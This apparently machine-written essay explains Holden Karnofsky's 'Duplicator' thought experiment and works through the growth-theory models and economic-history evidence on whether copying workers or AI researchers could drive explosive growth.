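# Holden Karnofsky's Duplicator: copying workers and explosive economic growth

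## Karnofsky's argument that copying people would make the economy explode

In *The Duplicator*, a thought experiment about economic growth, Holden Karnofsky (2021) imagines a machine that instantly makes a fully functioning copy of an adult. He borrowed the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* and argued that it would speed up growth until the world economy doubled every year, or even every month. His reasoning belongs to a line of thought in growth economics in which the number of people sets the pace of invention. He meant the machine as a simple model of what advanced AI, or detailed computer simulations of people, might do. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By August 2025 he was working at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The most important century* (2025).

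Karnofsky stipulates that anyone can use the machine. A copy starts from the original's present mental state or an earlier one, so Karnofsky could make a replica of himself as of 1 January 2015. Unlike copies in many films, these function normally and do not decay or turn evil. There is no limit on their number, but each has a noticeable cost, so how many are made depends on how much the economy can afford.

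Ordinary cloning is a much weaker technology than the Duplicator, because a clone shares the donor's DNA but begins as a baby with none of the donor's skills and takes years to grow up. Some readers wondered whether the argument was a case for cloning the mathematician John von Neumann, or for having more children. Karnofsky replied that it supported no conclusion about either, since ordinary cloning is not instant and both would have far less extreme consequences.

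Another reader complained that a machine able to rebuild a person atom by atom might as well be magic, and that a technology which could be 400 or 99,900 years away cannot show anything about the present century. The complaint would be fair if Karnofsky expected someone to build a Duplicator, but when asked directly, he confirmed that he had digital people and AI in mind. The post is the second in Cold Takes' series *The Most Important Century*, which argues that the 21st century could shape humanity's entire future. The opening post argues that humanity will probably spread through the galaxy eventually, and the Duplicator post explains how that might happen soon.

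### The shortage of rare people

Karnofsky makes two claims for the machine, and the more intuitive one concerns people who are hard to replace. He thinks much of today's economy goes into stretching the time of a few overbooked people, with many others working around their schedules. Copies of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would make. Copies of Beyoncé could each study a different genre or live a different life to gather material, and make as many albums as there was demand for. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for helping invent the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for, and some could take up physics or computer science.

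Commenters found the first two examples odd. People want Pichai's time because he is the chief executive, and a copy in middle management can't make the decisions they need from him. A Beyoncé concert might also be worth less if there were a thousand Beyoncés. In reply, another commenter suggested giving every copy the original's authority, much as many identical servers can all approve the same change to a customer's account. But the copies' memories would diverge as soon as they were made, and a hundred chief executives would soon overrule one another without knowing it. A copied chief executive also may not want to be a middle manager, since he would still have the ambition that made him chief executive.

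The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* later used Pichai for the same purpose, with AI copies of him replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. In that essay, the copies share one vision and have no interests apart from the company's. Karnofsky assumes only that the copies are ordinary people with the original's motives.

The Doudna example holds up better, because an experiment gives the same result whether or not the person running it is unique. A commenter proposed a similar fix, copying excellent engineers nobody has heard of. But filling every important job with the best person available would raise output only once, because there would then be nobody better to put in. Explosive growth needs gains that keep compounding, so Karnofsky turns to a different argument, which works even if the people being copied are average.

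### The ideas feedback loop

In standard economic models, total output depends on labour (people working), capital (machines, energy and nearly everything else that goes into production) and productivity (how much a given amount of labour and capital yields). An extra person adds to labour and may also have an idea that raises productivity. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by everyone at once. A tractor ploughs one field at a time, but once somebody thinks of a better way of rotating crops, every farmer in the world can use it without leaving less for the others.

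Karnofsky describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier built a similar model. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Kremer assumed that output per person stayed at subsistence, so every gain in output led to more people, and that technology improved at a rate proportional to the population. Most growth models include the steps from people to ideas and from ideas to output, but Karnofsky notes that they usually leave out the step from output back to people because it does not describe the present world.

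He illustrates the loop with food. Two units of food support two people. Each of them has an idea that doubles the harvest, so two units become four and then eight, which support eight people. Those eight people each have an idea that raises the harvest by only half, but together their ideas raise it to about 205 units (8 × 1.5⁸). The harvest grows fourfold in the first round and almost 26-fold in the second, even though each idea adds less.

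A third round would bring 205 ideas, and their effect would depend on how quickly ideas get worse. If each added 2% to the harvest, food would grow about 58-fold and growth would keep accelerating. If each added only 1%, food would grow less than eightfold and growth would slow.

People alive today are used to fairly steady growth. An economy growing at a constant 2% a year doubles every 35 years. When growth accelerates, the percentage rises and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth seems to have accelerated over the very long run. According to figures that 80,000 Hours gives in introducing an interview with Karnofsky, world output grew by under 0.1% a year for most of human history and has grown by more than 2% a year since about 1800. Karnofsky thinks the loop fits the past 5,000 years of data reasonably well, but he acknowledges that this is still debated.

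More recently, though, growth has been steady. Income per person in the United States has risen remarkably evenly, by about 2% a year, for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones (2026) observes in *AI与我们的经济未来*. Karnofsky attributes this to the demographic transition, after which richer societies had fewer children instead of more. Before the transition, extra output led to more people, which completed the feedback loop and made growth accelerate. Since then, extra output has made people richer instead of more numerous, so growth has been roughly constant. A Duplicator would restore the loop by turning extra output into extra people again. Raising children takes money, a great deal of their parents' time and energy, and many years before they can contribute to research, whereas a copy requires only resources and can start work the same day.

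Karnofsky's argument requires a large share of output to go into copying year after year, but he says little about why people would choose to spend it that way. Parents in rich countries could afford more children than their ancestors had, but chose not to have them. Employers have a clearer motive, since a copied engineer could start work immediately. But if the copy is a free person who can leave and who keeps the wages, it is less clear who would pay for the machine time.

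### A worked example

Karnofsky gives a numerical example in a footnote. An economy starts with 100 people who make 100 units of resources a year. Every 10 units allow them to create one more copy. They also have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all, and productivity rises by another 5%. Applying the same rules to later years gives the following results.

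| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 122 | 1.10 | 134 | 16.0% |
| 10 | 283 | 1.55 | 439 | 20.5% |
| 20 | 1,676 | 2.53 | 4,236 | 30.3% |

The rise from 15.5% to 16.0% looks small, but it continues, and output more than doubles between years 47 and 48. Karnofsky's spreadsheet eventually fills with error messages because the numbers are too large for the software. A second version, in which the population simply grows exponentially, runs for about 1,000 years without this problem, and he concludes that the population's behaviour is the key difference.

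Growth accelerates in this example because the price of a copy stays at 10 units while each worker produces more and more. A copy costs ten years of one person's output at the start, about four years' output in year 20, and a single year's output by year 48. The example doesn't quite show the ideas feedback loop, because productivity rises by 5% in the second year, just as it did in the first, although there are now 110 people to have ideas. If the price of a copy instead kept pace with output per person, as it might if making a copy took mostly skilled labour, the population would grow by 10% a year and output by 15.5% a year indefinitely. That growth would be very fast, but it would not accelerate.

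The feedback loop returns if the number of ideas grows with the population. If 100 people have five ideas, 110 people should have five and a half, and growth in the third year would be 16.6% instead of 16.0%. Growth would accelerate even if copies never became cheaper relative to wages.

That version has the opposite fault of assuming that the thousandth idea is as easy to find as the first. The footnote's flat 5% doesn't explicitly account for ideas getting harder to find either, except that the rate stays at 5% as the population grows. Karnofsky concedes in another footnote that a growing population speeds up technology only if it grows faster than ideas get harder to find. The spreadsheet can't settle whether the population would grow that fast, which is the main question about the Duplicator for growth theory.

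The example simplifies in other ways that matter less. It has no capital, so 110 people produce 10% more than 100 simply because there are more of them, and it doesn't separate the resources people live on from those they use to make copies. If they used only half of their resources for copying, growth would begin at about 10% instead of 15.5%, but it would still rise every year. One commenter raised a more difficult objection, that a thousand copies working on one problem must each take the time to understand it, then divide it up and talk to one another. The arithmetic doesn't account for the time and effort this would take.

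### What Karnofsky concludes

If a Duplicator made economic growth accelerate as it did in the past, David Roodman's projection of economic history would loosely imply an infinitely large economy sometime in the next century. Karnofsky says this cannot happen, because the galaxy's atoms and energy would set a limit. But he thinks that before reaching that limit, the world economy could double every year or every month, instead of every few decades as it has lately. Monthly doubling would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. For this reason he ranks the Duplicator above warp drives and teleporters, which minds would have to invent anyway. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* argues that simulated people would have an even more dramatic effect.

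Karnofsky thinks copying people might end scarcity, or it might set off a race in which people make as many copies of themselves as they can in the hope of taking over the population. He also allows for many outcomes in between.

A commenter raised the same worry about wages. An exceptional employee who makes a dozen copies is no longer exceptional, and each of the thirteen has less bargaining power unless they form something like a union and refuse to undercut one another. Another commenter replied that this would not change the overall outcome, because what matters is the growing number of talented people. That is right about total output, but it doesn't answer the question about living standards. In Kremer's model, the population grows as fast as food allows, so output per person never rises above subsistence. Karnofsky assumed in his spreadsheet that output per person would rise by 5%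 a year.

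## What growth theory says about an economy that can copy workers

Karnofsky's argument depends on whether a growing population of copies would find ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Growth economists can put that question in a single equation, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, write it like this:

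g ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, L is the number of researchers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at once. Doubling the researchers would double the pace of progress if λ were 1, but would raise it by only about 41% if λ were 0.5, because some researchers would get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

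With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. If λ is 1 and β is 3, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers improve it at an eighth of the original growth rate. Technology keeps improving, but a steady growth rate requires ever more researchers. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because progress comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

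Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how severe the problem is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared growth with research effort in the US economy as a whole, and in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and found that each researcher contributed less and less growth in almost every case. For the whole economy, growth per unit of research effort halved every 13 years, so the United States had to double its effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. With λ set to 1, they estimated β at 3.4. Trammell and Korinek give λ/β as about one third.

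On that estimate, a research workforce growing by 1% a year supports technical progress of only a third of 1% a year. According to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the United States has grown faster than its long-run rate for over 50 years, partly because education improved and a rising share of effort went into research. Neither the share of people who are educated nor the share of effort that goes into research can exceed 100%, so growth could slow markedly without a new source of researchers.

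### The condition for a singularity

A Duplicator would be such a source. Suppose the economy makes people, and the machines they use, in proportion to its output. Let L now stand for people and machines together, and let α (alpha) be their combined share in production. If α is 0.95, then 1% more people and machines raise output by only 0.95%, because they have to share a fixed factor, an input such as land that nobody can multiply. The fixed factor's share is 1−α, in this case 5%.

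Trammell and Korinek work out the consequences in three steps, which they write for machines and then extend to people:

1. Output Y depends on technology and on people and machines: Y ∝ A × L^α.
2. People and machines grow in proportion to output, so L ∝ A × L^α. Solving for L gives L ∝ A^(1/(1−α)).
3. Putting this into the research equation gives g ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β).

If the exponent in the last line is positive, better technology makes technology improve faster. This happens when

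λ/(1−α) > β

and the model then has a finite-time singularity, meaning that output reaches infinity on a definite date. Infinity can arrive that soon because the doublings get shorter. If the first takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into 20 years. No real economy can do this, so the singularity shows only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

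Suppose that people and machines increase by 10% a year. If λ/β is one third, they can sustain technical progress of about 3.3% a year. With a 5% land share, crowding reduces output per person by 0.5% a year. Progress outweighs this loss, so each worker can pay for more copies than before, and growth accelerates. If land's share were 40%, crowding would reduce output per person by 4% a year, more than progress could add, and growth would slow. The two effects balance when land's share equals λ/β, which is one third in this example.

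Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same condition in different symbols. Using 0.32 for the Bloom estimate, they find that the inputs that grow with output need a combined share of only 68%. Capital, with a share of about a third, is the only such input today, since extra output no longer leads to extra people. A Duplicator would make people another such input and raise the combined share to about 95%.

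Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are a "trivial consequence" of knife-edge assumptions about returns to scale, and raises the possibility that research has diminishing returns. The objection holds for models without research, in which growth explodes only if doubling the copyable inputs more than doubles output. Here, β already accounts for diminishing returns in research, and the condition holds by a wide margin, failing only if the fixed share rises nearly sevenfold from 5%.

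The share might rise that far, however. The derivation assumes that it stays constant as the population grows. But if some natural resource is essential to production, that resource becomes scarcer and more expensive as everything else multiplies, and its share climbs towards 100%. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is distant. Natural resources account for less than 5% of the economy and their share is not appreciably rising, while humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. They expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before resources become a bottleneck, if that ever happens.

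A more immediate weakness is the assumption that copies multiply in proportion to output. This requires the price of a copy, measured in goods, to stay constant while workers become more productive. If the price rose in proportion to output per person, growth would be fast but steady, as it would be in Karnofsky's spreadsheet. With the population growing by 10% a year, technical progress would settle at 3.3% a year and output growth at nearly 13%.

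*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's model to AI research and points out that the exponents may change, so a feedback loop can accelerate growth for a while and then weaken. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to many research sectors that help one another, and finds that growth explodes if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

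### If research has a speed limit

Second-wave endogenous growth theory is a rival to Jones's equation. Both try to explain why a century of rapid growth in the number of researchers has not made the economy grow faster. The second-wave theory holds that a larger population develops a wider range of products, so the research effort devoted to each product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by showing that individual products also need ever more research to keep improving. But as Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* explains, entrepreneurs may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start on a new one.

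Trammell found that almost all of the rival models have the strange implication that an economy could produce infinite output in arbitrarily little time if it quickly narrowed its range of products and concentrated its research on those that remained. The exception is a 1998 model by the economist Alwyn Young, in which extra researchers working on the same product soon add very little. Trammell concludes that if the rival school is right, there is probably a ceiling on how fast technology can improve, however many researchers there are. He thinks ideas getting harder to find explains most but not all of the historical pattern, and he worries that AI forecasters rely too heavily on Jones's approach.

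The Bloom estimate cannot rule out a ceiling, because it gives only the ratio of λ to β. Both could be large, or both could be close to zero, in which case extra researchers would hardly matter. This leaves four cases for an economy that can copy workers:

| | No fixed factor | A fixed factor with share 1−α |
|---|---|---|
| **No ceiling on progress from extra researchers** | Finite-time singularity | Finite-time singularity only if λ/(1−α) > β |
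| **Technology can grow no faster than g** | Double-exponential growth | Steady growth at g/(1−α) |

Without a fixed factor or a ceiling, the economy reaches a singularity no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Part of each worker's output goes into making more workers, so the population grows faster as technology improves. Faster population growth in turn makes technology grow faster, and this feedback occurs for any λ above zero.

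A ceiling on how fast technology can improve breaks the feedback loop, but workers can still produce more workers. Without a fixed factor of production, the growth rate itself then grows exponentially ("double-exponential" growth). If technology improves at a maximum rate of 1% a year, the economy's growth rate doubles about every 70 years. The growth rate eventually passes any level, but output always remains finite.

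With both a ceiling and a fixed factor, growth settles at a constant rate, equal to the rate of technical progress divided by land's share. If technical progress is 1% a year and land's share is 5%, the economy grows 20% a year. If technical progress is 1.5%, which Bloom and colleagues give as the average pace of productivity growth, the economy grows 30% a year, the threshold at which Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive. Copying could therefore produce explosive growth even if a billion extra researchers never sped up invention.

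The formula gives only the eventual growth rate, and the economy might take a very long time to reach it. Suppose that technology improves by 1% a year, a constant share of output goes into copying, and the population at first grows by 10% a year. After 70 years, output would still be growing by less than 14% a year. For people alive when the Duplicator appeared, the price of a copy would matter more than the long-run formula.

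### Why people might not get richer

Total output can explode while output per person stays flat, as in Kremer's model, if the number of people always keeps pace with output. In the economy growing at 20% a year, better technology adds 1% a year to each person's output, but crowding takes the same 1% away, since 5% of 20% is 1%. Landowners collect 5% of total output, so their rents grow by 20% a year while wages stay flat. Trammell and Korinek find similarly that if AI lets machines fully replace workers and land is fixed, wages stagnate even when technology makes both more productive.

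People would get richer if the population, including copies, grew more slowly than output, perhaps because people preferred to spend the gains on themselves. They would also get richer if production didn't depend on a fixed factor such as land, because output per person would then rise with technology however many people there were. Karnofsky's spreadsheet leaves out land, so crowding never holds back output per person.

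### Whether copies are as good as new people

In Jones's equation L is a headcount, so a copy counts for as much as any other new researcher. But a copy of an able researcher might contribute more than a typical new recruit. If the ablest people became researchers first, average ability has fallen as research has expanded. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while research's share of the workforce tripled.

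Their evidence is that researchers who left for other work had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Pay is an imperfect guide to scientific ability, but if the estimate is roughly right, some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from weaker recruits. Allowing for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. Trammell and Korinek give the corrected λ/β as about 0.6, so the condition for a singularity would hold with a fixed share of up to about 60%.

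Copying avoids the decline in ability, since the thousandth copy of Jennifer Doudna is as able as the first. But the copies also share her training, hunches and blind spots, and may well choose the same experiment. In growth theory, this duplication is a bigger concern for research than for ordinary work. A second identical factory doubles the number of cars made, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds nothing, because everyone can already use the idea.

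Trammell (2026) built this into a general argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, wrote about automated researchers, but most of his reasoning applies to copied people too. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He calls this parallelizability. The standard equation allows for some duplicated effort by setting λ below 1, but it still puts no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast.

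Trammell thinks that cannot be right, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify an improvement, install it and test it, and the next improvement may depend on the result. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but they would have to build it first. So a project can use only so many researchers at any moment, though better tools raise that limit over time. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology" and includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has limited progress more than the tools have, but a sudden explosion in the number of researchers could reverse that.

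What happens next depends on how fast the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the limit makes no difference and the standard result stands.
- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential progress, extra researchers may raise the growth rate, but it does not go on rising.

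In the slowest of these cases, research has a speed limit like the one in the bottom row of the table. That would rule out a singularity driven by research alone, but copied workers could still build factories, grow food and pay for more copies, so an economy with a Duplicator could grow at 20% a year or more.

Trammell argues that no number of computers could escape the limit by trying everything at once. An AI model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings even if each parameter could take only two values. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure big enough to store them all. Experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what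 to try.

Copies that think alike make this harder. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, Einstein's great opponent on the subject. He says the same would apply to AI, even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, because the instances share so many biases.

Anyone can use Karnofsky's machine, so an economy could get some variety of ideas by copying Einstein, Bohr, and thousands of less famous people who disagree with both of them. It could also train copies of one person differently, as Karnofsky suggests for Doudna. But retraining takes years, and copying a wider range of people gives up some of the gain from copying only the best.

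AI systems may have more ways to avoid the problem. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination, because new instances can start with everything their predecessors knew and share code and experimental records without years of training. Developers can alter artificial minds far more easily than human ones, so they should eventually be able to build teams more varied than any human team. Each instance could also become a better researcher over time, and presumably none would leave to start a competitor. Trammell and Korinek add that extra resources could go into larger minds instead of more of them. Human researchers exchange information slowly between separate brains, but a single large system might consider combinations of ideas that no person could hold in mind at once.

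Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks forecasts of its timing leave out a quantity that almost nobody has measured. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then test whether better coordination software raised that size, and by how much. The experiment would need careful design because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which could be mistaken for the effect of having too many agents.

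## Whether economic history shows the feedback loop

Growth theory describes what would happen if the ideas feedback loop were operating. Karnofsky also claims that the loop sped up growth for thousands of years, until the demographic transition broke it. If he is right, a Duplicator would restart the loop.

### Roodman's model of world output

Karnofsky's evidence for the long acceleration comes mainly from David Roodman, a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put together estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion. It implies these average growth rates:

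| Period | Average growth a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

Growth was about 700 times as fast in the last period as in the first, although it slowed in the first millennium CE and again after 1973. Roodman fitted an equation to the series which, leaving out a very small term for depreciation, looks like this:

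growth rate = s × output^B + random shocks

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B were 0, growth would not tend to speed up, and if B were 1, doubling output would double the growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46 and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. An economy growing at 3% a year would have to double six times before it grew at 30%.

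The random shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, shows 20 simulated histories that all start from the real figure for 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations.

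Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible. But starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹. That probability is conditional on the equation being right and continuing to apply. The chance that the equation is wrong, or that it stopped applying some time in the 20th century, is vastly larger.

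### Why 2047 is too early

Without the shocks, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate). At 3% growth that is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years, which puts the date around 2080. For output to become infinite by 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Roodman's fitted equation gives about 7% for that year, but in his data output grew by only 2.9%. The 2047 date therefore assumes that random shocks caused the slow growth of recent decades, and that the economy will soon return to the much faster growth of the fitted curve.

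Roodman found the same problem by refitting the model at each date, using only earlier data, and checking where the next observation fell. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, while all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, its errors would be independent, but they failed a statistical test of independence. The industrial revolution was more sudden than the model's smooth curve, and growth since then has been steadier.

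Karnofsky can explain the recent shortfall, because the demographic transition should have stopped the acceleration. The timing is about right. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and when Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median date moved from 2047 to 2175. But this explains only one event, after the fact, and US history fits less well. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. However, Americans use ideas from the rest of the world, so the US birth rate may not matter much.

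In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and forecast that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they chose the date tongue in cheek. The population fell below their curve within a few decades. Anyone who believes in the feedback loop can reasonably say that von Foerster described it correctly just before it broke, but then a good fit to 2,000 years of data gave no warning of the break.

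### Explosion or collapse

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and supports this with a second model in which labour, capital, skills and technology all grow out of reinvested output. He simulated two economies whose starting stocks of capital, skills and technology differed by about a third of 1%. One stagnated for centuries and then grew explosively from around 1800, while the other never escaped poverty. In his view, standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model.

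He then added natural resources, which renew slowly and which production uses up. Their gradual build-up brought the explosion forward by about 1,000 years, but as output took off, it consumed resources faster than they could recover, and then fell to zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably change their behaviour as resources ran short, a response his model leaves out. Still, while a fixed supply of land can slow an economy of copied workers, the feedback that drives its growth could end in collapse if the copies destroy something they depend on.

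### Garfinkel's case against a smooth acceleration

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the long acceleration happened. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he found very little evidence that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single jump explains the data at least as well as a trend going back to the Stone Age.

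His first complaint is about the data. As far as he could tell, Michael Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which economists have used to test the feedback loop, go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman took his population figures for the years before 1500 from a historical atlas, which says its numbers weren't just pulled out of the sky, then adds, "Well, not often." Estimates of income per person before 1500 exist for only a few dates, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population.

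Plausible errors in these figures can remove the acceleration. In Roodman's series, the population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500, so growth was faster after 1 CE than before. But if the true figure for 1 CE was 50% higher, growth was slightly slower afterwards. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman himself used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for that date.

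Roodman tested how errors in the historical data would affect his forecast. When he cut the earliest figures by almost two-thirds, with smaller cuts for later dates, the median forecast date for the explosion moved only to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. The forecast therefore doesn't depend much on the general level of ancient output. But the test doesn't show that growth rose steadily over time, because he shifted all the figures in the same direction, and an error in a single century could create or hide an acceleration.

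Garfinkel's other argument is that the industrial revolution looks like a change in how economies grew. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, animals, wind and water. Much of their growth came from new crops and newly cleared land, and almost none from organised research. The revolution also began in Britain, when China had roughly 30 times as many people and, on the usual account, hardly any technological progress. This is hard to explain if population sets the pace of invention.

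Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that a larger population can try out more ways of organising a society. That may be so, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as an idea that somebody had. The China example is weaker evidence against a claim about the whole world than against a claim about single countries, since British inventors could draw on ideas from abroad. But it suggests that something besides population size determined when growth took off.

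The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He argued that a model with several growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also asked why, if the industrial revolution had many causes, they all arrived together, and he noted that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same.

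Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested too strict a claim. A growth rate proportional to output means a B of 1, but any B above zero makes growth accelerate and eventually leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. When he fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Because that range includes zero, the pre-industrial figures don't show whether B was above zero, even before allowing for how unreliable they are.

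Because his model had failed to predict output in 1820, Roodman conceded in return that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

### If growth came in jumps

A history of sudden jumps might still be evidence that another is coming. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the past two million years of economic growth as a series of "growth modes", each with a steady doubling time that was shorter for farmers than for foragers and much shorter for industry. He calculated that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, it could come within a century and leave the world economy doubling every two weeks or less. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years would end within 40 years if it lasted for 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any mode so far.

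In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky uses Hanson's paper to consider how much of his own argument would hold if the smooth pattern turned out to be wrong. Karnofsky would have to drop Roodman's extrapolation, but he thinks a good replacement would probably still give a fair chance of explosive growth this century. He admits that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any regular pattern. The theoretical case for the Duplicator would still hold, he says, though it would be somewhat weaker without historical support.

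That is right, but the two versions of history support different claims. A smooth acceleration would be evidence for the feedback loop, because growth would have risen with the size of the economy as the loop predicts. Hanson's modes show only that growth can change suddenly. If coal or better institutions caused the last jump, that jump is no evidence that extra people would cause the next. Garfinkel himself thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but the next jump need not have anything to do with population.

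### From 3% to 30%

A 2021 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy contains a simpler argument from history. Growth has already risen tenfold, from about 0.3% a year to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, has some precedent. In a review of the report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting growth rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones considers it well established that growth rose by about three percentage points, but nobody has ever seen it rise by 30.

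Davidson replied with a story about two economists in 1600. One says growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, so 3% shouldn't be ruled out. The other answers that the ratio is unreliable, that growth has only risen by 0.3 points, and that at 3% the economy would double in an absurdly short 25 years. The first economist turned out to be right. Davidson doesn't think this proves that 30% growth is possible, only that its strangeness is a poor reason to dismiss it.

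The story works for that limited purpose, but he chose a date just before the largest acceleration on record. An economist who made the same argument in 1973 would not have seen an acceleration yet. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output. That would exclude a starting point of zero, but it wouldn't set the ratio at ten, because in Roodman's series output doubled more than five times before 1 CE at an average of about 0.04% a year, and the growth rate has since risen about 75-fold.

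Davidson conceded that the problem with the ratio made him less inclined to rely on it. Jones found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade. Over a century, it would make people about 250 billion times richer, which he considered practically the same as a singularity.

All of these extrapolations rely on data from a world whose population has never grown much faster than 2% a year. A Duplicator would remove that limit, so past growth rates are a poor guide to how fast an economy with one would grow. There is also no recorded case of the loop breaking and then restarting, so there is no historical evidence on whether extra output would again produce extra workers.

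## Whether AI systems would act like copied workers

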